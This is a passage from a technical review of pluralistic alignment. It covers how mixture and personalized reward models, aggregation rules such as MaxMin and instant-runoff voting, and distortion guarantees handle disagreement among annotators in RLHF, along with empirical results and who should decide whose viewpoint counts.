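The other 68% are hard to use because the chance of a split depends on more than the average lead. If both types had a lead of 0.5, the average would be the same, but they would split only 47% of the time. In direct training, a language model represents only a single lead for each pair of responses, not how that lead divides among the types. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any consistent loss for direct training must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree.

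The proposed remedy brings back reward models. The developer trains one for each type on all of that type's labels, averages their scores, and uses the averages to relabel the comparisons. The developer then runs direct training on the new labels. In the example, A's lead of 0.5 means that the relabeled data would favor A 62% of the time instead of 57%. This method is consistent and efficient if the developer can learn each type's rewards, but it requires training and storing several models.

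A cheaper correction needs only pairs of comparisons by the same person. From these, the developer can estimate how much the lead varies between people, $V$, and add a term to the predicted share:

$$P(A \succ B) \approx \sigma(\bar d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar d)\,V$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average lead, and $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the S-shaped curve. In the example, the true share is 57%; the uncorrected formula predicts 62%, and the corrected one predicts 56%. The correction is approximate, but it uses every comparison.

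To test the unanimous-only loss, the researchers simulated three types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for directly trained language models. However, the test left out the method's main drawback, which is that it discards comparisons on which annotators disagree. The researchers redrew the simulated choices for each comparison until all three types agreed, but real annotators would not keep answering until they reached a consensus.

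### Placing new users

A deployed model will mostly serve people who never labeled anything. It can start with the population average and update as they make choices. In the 58% example, the mixture first gives a new user a 58% chance of picking A. After the user picks A once, the predicted chance of picking A in the next equivalent comparison is 0.93 × 0.9 + 0.07 × 0.1 = 84%.

Real comparisons rarely divide people so sharply, and the number of answers needed varies a lot. In Bose and colleagues' experiments, new users supplied 9 labels in PersonalLLM, 50 in TL;DR and about 4 in PRISM. LoRe's accuracy rose steadily with more labels, while VPL and PAL barely improved. VPL's encoder also takes a fixed number of answers, according to Kalra and colleagues, so it suits a short questionnaire better than feedback that builds up over months.

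Users need to answer fewer questions if the questions are chosen well. Poddar and colleagues picked the comparisons whose answers would reveal most about the user, and matched the performance of randomly chosen comparisons with half as many. That result comes from simulated robots and hasn't been tested on chatbot users.

A service can also learn users' preferences while they use it. In *Black-Box Test-Time Personalization*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first learn from each user separately, then detect clusters of similar users and pool the feedback within each cluster. Two users count as similar if they would pick the same responses, even if one has much stronger preferences, so more people can share data. Their guarantees assume that the clusters exist, and their language experiment used constructed preferences.

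If the annotators who supplied the training data were too alike, no amount of feedback from a new user can make up for it. Suppose they all give equal weight to warnings and brevity. The model then learns only the sum of the two, so it can't serve someone who cares only about brevity. Kang proves more generally that personalization achieves the best possible learning rates only if the training users' weights vary in every direction that could change which response is best for someone. A developer should therefore recruit more varied annotators before collecting more labels from the same people.

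### Clusters that change with the topic

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues criticize fixed clusters because people who agree on one topic may not agree on another. One version of PAL partly addresses this by making each person's ideal point depend on the prompt. The shared prototypes move with the topic, but a person's weights on them stay fixed, so two people with the same weights still agree about everything. Letting the weights vary by topic would remove this limit, but it would leave fewer labels for estimating each person's weights on a given topic. An annotator with 67 comparisons on five topics has about 13 for each, and perhaps only a few of those would help tell the clusters apart.

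To check whether one set of clusters works across topics, a developer can first assign annotators to clusters using their labels on one topic, then predict their choices on another. If the clusters still predict those choices better than a pooled model does, one set is enough. If they improve predictions only within the same topic, the developer could keep separate outputs for the topics where they help and use the pooled score everywhere else.

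## Deciding how the viewpoints shape the final model

Even when each cluster has its own scores, a chatbot can give only one answer at a time. The developer can train a single model on some combination of the scores, train a separate model for each cluster, or train one model that users steer through a setting or their past choices. A compromise model is the simplest to build and test. The other two options can serve people better, but only if the developer knows which cluster each user belongs to.

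### One example under several rules

Suppose cluster 1 contains 60% of people and cluster 2 the other 40%. The two clusters score three responses as follows:

| Response | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Weighted average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Z | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Majority choice picks X, because most people are in cluster 1 and rank X first. The weighted average also picks X. A rule that protects the worst-off cluster picks Z, because X and Y each leave one cluster with nothing.

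If a better draft raises Z to 0.7 in both clusters, Z's average rises above X's and the averaging rule switches to Z. Majority choice still picks X, because cluster 1 ranks X first.

The average also depends on the sizes of the clusters. With Z at 0.55, X has the higher average only if cluster 1 contains more than 55% of people. An estimate of 60% from 100 randomly chosen annotators has a standard error of about 5 points, so it can't reliably show which response has the higher average. Annotators also usually aren't a random sample of users.

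The rule that protects the worst-off cluster comes from MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024). It learns a reward model for each cluster and trains the language model to maximize the lowest expected reward among the clusters. Because the rule uses expected reward, a model can sometimes do better by varying its answers. If Z scored only 0.45, for example, the model could instead give X half the time and Y half the time, for an average of 0.5 in each cluster.

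Other rules fall between the average and the minimum. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, use a formula from earlier work that covers the whole range. If cluster $k$ has share $w_k$ and gives a response the score $r_k$, a version weighted by cluster size is

$$A_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\sum_k w_k\, e^{\alpha r_k}$$

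As $\alpha$ approaches zero, this becomes the weighted average. A very negative $\alpha$ gives the lowest score and a very positive one gives the highest. In the example, the choice switches from X to Z once $\alpha$ falls below about −0.4. The annotators' labels don't determine what $\alpha$ should be.

A steerable model could give X to cluster 1 and Y to cluster 2, for a score of 1 for everyone. If it sometimes puts people in the wrong cluster, its average score equals the share of people it places correctly. It beats giving everyone X if that share is above 60%, and beats giving everyone the improved Z if it is above 70%. Steering doesn't help when many people have to share one answer, such as a notice to a whole company, or when the answer mainly affects someone other than the user.

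### Why the clusters' scores have no common scale

The example assumes that a score of 0.55 means the same thing in both clusters, but comparisons can't establish this. A Bradley–Terry model learns only differences between scores, and the size of those differences depends on how consistently people choose. Someone who cares a lot but answers hastily will get small score differences, just like someone who barely cares. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) makes the same point about models of individual annotators, in which larger weights imply more consistent choices.

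Hasty answers can change the result. Suppose Z would score 0.7 in both clusters, but the people in cluster 2 answer so hastily that their fitted scores are halved. Z's average falls to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.56, and X wins with 0.60, although nobody's values have changed.

Protecting the worst-off cluster also requires a common zero point, for the reason given earlier about adding a constant to one type's rewards. With Z back at 0.55, adding 0.6 to all of cluster 2's scores raises X's lower score to 0.6, so the rule switches from Z to X.

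A developer could rescale each cluster's scores so that its worst response gets 0 and its best gets 1. This treats every cluster as caring equally about the outcome, and it makes the result depend on which responses are on the list. Suppose the developer adds a bad response that cluster 1 scores at −0.5 and cluster 2 at 0. Rescaling then raises Z's score in cluster 1 from 0.55 to 0.70, so Z's average becomes 0.64 and Z beats X, even though no one would choose the new response.

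Asking annotators whether each response is acceptable, as suggested earlier, would give the scores a more meaningful reference point, although people may set different standards.

### Voting with rankings

Another way to avoid the scale problem is to use only the order in which each person or cluster ranks the responses. Freedman's method, adaptive pluralistic alignment, does this with a jury of personal reward models. Each model is a weighted combination of shared rewards, much as in LoRe. When a user asks a question, a language model generates several responses, each reward model in the jury ranks them, and a voting rule selects one.

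Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those votes to each juror's next choice. This helps because language models often produce near-duplicate answers. If the list contained two copies of X, cluster 1's votes could split 30% to each, and Y would win a simple count of first choices with 40%. Instant-runoff voting would eliminate one copy and transfer its votes to the other, so X would still win.

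To keep up with changing values, the developer periodically collects comparisons from new people and learns only their weights, leaving the shared rewards fixed. The newest jurors replace the oldest. Keeping more rounds of jurors makes the jury larger but its views older. If the population's values shift by at most $\delta$ per round and the jury covers the last $\omega$ rounds, its age adds at most $(\omega-1)\delta/2$ to the error, or $2\delta$ for five rounds. Because the shared rewards are fixed, new jurors' weights can't represent a concern that none of those rewards captures.

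Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, using invented weights for six moral concerns such as equality and respect for authority. Each jury had 30 members and voted on answers about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all jurors came from the same century, four voting rules produced the same most frequent winner in 7 of 9 cases. With jurors from all three centuries, they did so for only one of the three questions.

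On the other two questions, instant-runoff voting and a count of first choices favored the 16th-century jury's answer, while the Borda count and Copeland's rule favored the 20th-century jury's. The simulated 16th-century jurors agreed with one another much more than the other jurors did, which probably concentrated their first-place votes. Developers can therefore expect some voting rules to favor a cluster whose members agree closely over a larger but more varied group.

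The outcome also depended on which jurors were drawn. When randomly drawn mixed juries decided the marriage question by instant-runoff voting, only 41% of them chose the most common winner. The experiment isolates the effects of the jury and the voting rule, but it can't show how often those effects would matter with real annotators.

### What comparisons can lose

Rankings don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang's theory of distortion measures how much this can matter. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) summarizes the theory and extends it to groups.

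Distortion is the average welfare from the best fixed policy divided by the average welfare from the policy learned from comparisons, in the worst case. A policy here can be a random mix of responses. Everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference between two utilities multiplied by $\beta$. A higher $\beta$ means more consistent choices. With one comparison per person and the same policy for everyone, the best distortion that any method can guarantee, even with unlimited people, is

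$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^\beta+1}{e^\beta-1}$$

At $\beta = 1$, people choose a perfect response over a worthless one 73% of the time, and the guaranteed distortion is 1.08, so the learned policy achieves at least 92% of the best possible welfare. At $\beta = 4$, they choose the perfect response 98% of the time, but the guaranteed distortion rises to 2.07, so the policy is guaranteed only about half of the best possible welfare.

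More consistent choices give a worse guarantee because they reveal less about how strong the preferences are. In the example with Z at 0.7, cluster 2 gains more from Z than cluster 1 loses. At $\beta = 1$, this makes cluster 2's choices more lopsided than cluster 1's, and Z beats X in 52% of all comparisons. At $\beta = 10$, nearly everyone picks their favorite, so X wins 57% of comparisons despite its lower average utility.

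Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in comparisons across the population. Oko and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF with capped rewards can also do fairly well on average. But a good average can hide a badly served cluster. In the original example, X has the highest average but gives cluster 2 nothing.

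Brodkey and colleagues therefore extend the guarantee to every group at once. This is easy if the groups don't overlap, because the developer can learn a policy for each. But one person can be a parent, a doctor and over 60, and 20 overlapping groups could produce about a million combinations. Their algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), keeps one mix of responses per group and gives each user a blend of their groups' mixes. Each comparison a user makes updates the mixes for all their groups.

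The number of comparisons needed grows only slowly with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest one. For the same accuracy, a smallest group with 1% of the population requires 25 times as many comparisons as one with 25%. The guarantee improves when a group's members share a favorite response, and the distortion can then approach 1. Clusters based on preferences should meet this condition more often than demographic groups do. But GLHF can't find the clusters itself, so the developer has to define them before training and know which ones each user belongs to.

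The researchers simulated comparisons from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and used six overlapping groups, including the whole population, parents and people who work from home. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 with GLHF, 1.12 with a random coffee and 1.28 with NLHF. NLHF raised average welfare across the population but lowered it in several groups, so the worst-served group did better with a random coffee than with NLHF.

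These results are a useful warning about averages, although the researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a held-out sample of the ratings. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing different personas. The distortion for the worst-served group fell from 1.36 to 1.07, but these simulated ratings are weak evidence about real people.

### Effects on trained models

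*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison of ways to handle disagreement. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated, on five qualities, five responses to prompts about gender. This produced 27,375 ratings. The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven open models with direct preference optimization. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1.

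| How the researchers combined ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Took the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Kept one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. The raters, prompts and starting models were the same, so the difference comes from how the researchers built the training data, which also affected how much data there was. Each response had about three ratings, so keeping them all produced roughly three times as many labels as majority voting. Requiring unanimity discarded most of the data, since people disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses.

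Averaging leaves only one label per response but did almost as well as keeping every rating, so the extra labels can't be the main reason that keeping every rating beat majority voting. Averaging also removes the disagreement, so the experiment is better evidence against majority voting than for keeping viewpoints separate. With about three raters and five possible ratings, ties are common, and the researchers broke them at random. This may be why majority voting did little better than keeping one person's rating.

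Lower toxicity also doesn't mean that a model serves more viewpoints. Ali and colleagues trained one set of models on women's ratings and another on an equal number of men's ratings. The first set scored 0.035 lower on toxicity. This comparison isolates the effect of whose ratings the developer uses, but it doesn't test clusters of people with similar preferences. Agreement within the groups was low, at 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

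Srewa and colleagues compared aggregation rules more directly. They trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, to predict how people in different countries would answer survey questions, and treated each country as a group. Besides the average, minimum and maximum, they tested an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries the model has served badly. In a test that ranked the possible answers and scored how many were in the right position, three of the rules produced these results:

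| Rule used in training | Average score | Worst-served country's score |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The minimum rule did not help the worst-served country. It takes the lowest reward on each question, and that can come from a different country each time, so the rule may not have focused on the country that was worst off overall. The researchers recommend their adaptive rule, partly because they think it protects the worst-served groups, but the plain average did slightly better at that here. The differences are small, and the study used only one small model on multiple-choice questions.

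Their fairness index measures how similar the groups' rewards are, so a response that scores 0.1 in both clusters gets the same perfect 1 as a response that scores 0.9 in both. A developer should therefore report each cluster's score next to any index of equality.

Collective Constitutional AI combined viewpoints before any model scored a response. Members of the public voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, Polis sorted the voters into opinion groups, and Anthropic trained a model on statements with support across the groups. Comparing that model with one trained on the company's own principles can show the effect of changing the principles, but isolating the effect of requiring support across groups would need a third model, trained on the statements with the most support overall in the same vote.

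Choosing statements with broad support also leaves out the questions that divide people most. The model still has to answer those questions, and its answers depend on how it applies more general principles and on the rest of its training.

### Whose viewpoint should count

Whether a 60–40 split should lead to X, Y or Z depends partly on why the developer consulted annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators.

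In the first role, annotators apply the designer's judgment to cases the designer has no time to consider. OpenAI's researchers used annotators this way for InstructGPT. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they chose contractors partly for agreeing with them. If 40% of annotators in this role choose differently from the designer, they have misunderstood the task, and the designer can overrule them.

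In the second role, annotators provide evidence, which can be about a fact, such as whether a medicine dose is correct. If annotators are independently right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time, so majority voting makes sense. The evidence can also be about what a community believes, such as which words are offensive. In that case the 60–40 split is the finding, and a majority vote would discard it.

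In the third role, annotators have authority to decide how the model behaves. Coyne compares them to a small legislature and argues that they would need to be a random or representative sample, and that the developer would have to accept their decisions. Majority rule is a common starting point, but Coyne thinks a fair way of combining votes needs further moral argument. Participants in a Q study and ordinary paid annotators aren't sampled this way, so a cluster's share of the participants or annotators doesn't entitle it to the same share of influence.

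There are serious arguments for letting the developer decide. Coyne notes that companies have a reputation to protect and perhaps an interest in how their products respond to users, and that leaving the decision to them makes it clear who is responsible for harm. The main objection is that a few unelected people then decide for everyone else. Ali and colleagues argue that technical experts should support democratic inclusion instead of replacing it.

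Coyne proposes using different roles for different questions. The designer can choose a chatbot's tone, people with relevant knowledge can judge medicine doses, and a representative group can decide whether the chatbot should take sides in political controversies. This is better than one rule for everything, but many answers raise several of these questions at once. A reply about stopping a medicine involves facts, tone and how far to respect the patient's choice. Coyne acknowledges that someone still has to decide how much each part counts, and suggests applying the same three roles to that decision. But that raises the same question again, so at some point someone has to choose without consulting annotators. At present that is usually the developer.

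Coyne also warns developers against presenting their own decision as the public's. This would happen if a company removed annotators who disagreed with its rules and then claimed that the rest represented society.

### Clusters with unsafe preferences

A cluster can pass every statistical test even if its members prefer answers that would harm people, as the LMArena votes against refusals suggest. Some aggregation rules give such a cluster more influence. If its members give every safe answer a low score, it becomes the worst-off cluster, and a rule that protects the worst-off will focus on satisfying it. An adaptive rule that gives more weight to badly served groups has the same problem, and a steerable model would give the cluster's members the harmful answers they prefer.

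The developer can exclude unsafe responses before applying the aggregation rule. If X is unsafe in the original example, only Y and Z remain, and the weighted average selects Z. Coyne's roles support such limits because a majority can't make a dangerous dose safe, and even annotators with authority don't need unlimited discretion.

Whoever defines "unsafe" can exclude any viewpoint they dislike. For example, someone who thinks adults should receive frank information about drugs is more permissive than average but isn't necessarily asking for anything harmful. Developers can limit this power by publishing the exclusion rule before they see the clusters, applying it to responses instead of people, and treating risks to others more strictly than risks the user knowingly accepts. Someone still has to judge what is unsafe, but these steps make that judgment easier to challenge.

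### Very small clusters

Averaging gives a very small cluster almost no influence, while a rule that protects the worst-off can give it too much. If cluster 2 contained only 1% of people, that rule would still replace X with Z. Each person in the other 99% would lose 0.45 and each person in the 1% would gain 0.55, so the total loss would be 81 times the total gain. The small cluster's scores would also be the least accurate, and an error in them could determine everyone's answer.

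This doesn't justify ignoring small clusters. Coyne points out that people in a particular situation may be the only ones who can foresee how an answer would harm them, and that minorities may deserve some influence even when they are too few for ordinary representation. If one annotator explains that a response would endanger people with a rare illness, that explanation is evidence regardless of how many others agree.

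For such cases, setting a minimum standard is usually better than maximizing the lowest score. The developer could pick the response with the highest average score among those that every confirmed cluster finds acceptable. If no response qualifies, they could let users choose between versions. Before giving a small cluster this veto, the developer should recruit more people who might share its viewpoint and check that the cluster reappears.

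### Labels that stereotype

Naming clusters can lead people to assume that a statistical pattern holds for each individual. Ali and colleagues report that Black participants rated responses 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. This figure comes from an odds ratio, so if half of the White participants rated a response above a certain level, their model would predict that about 59% of Black participants did too. A chatbot that guessed a user's preferences from race would therefore be wrong very often.

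It is better to name clusters after what their members want, such as "warnings first" or "short answers", and to assign users to them by the users' own choices. Users should also be able to see and change their assignment. Even a neutral label can become a stereotype if the model treats everyone who wants short answers as impatient or as never wanting a warning.

If the developer removes demographic information entirely, they can no longer check whether the model serves some groups badly. They can instead collect this information with consent and use it to test the finished model without giving the model access to it. If the test shows that older users often reject the answers they receive, the developer should find out what those users want before adding a setting for older people.
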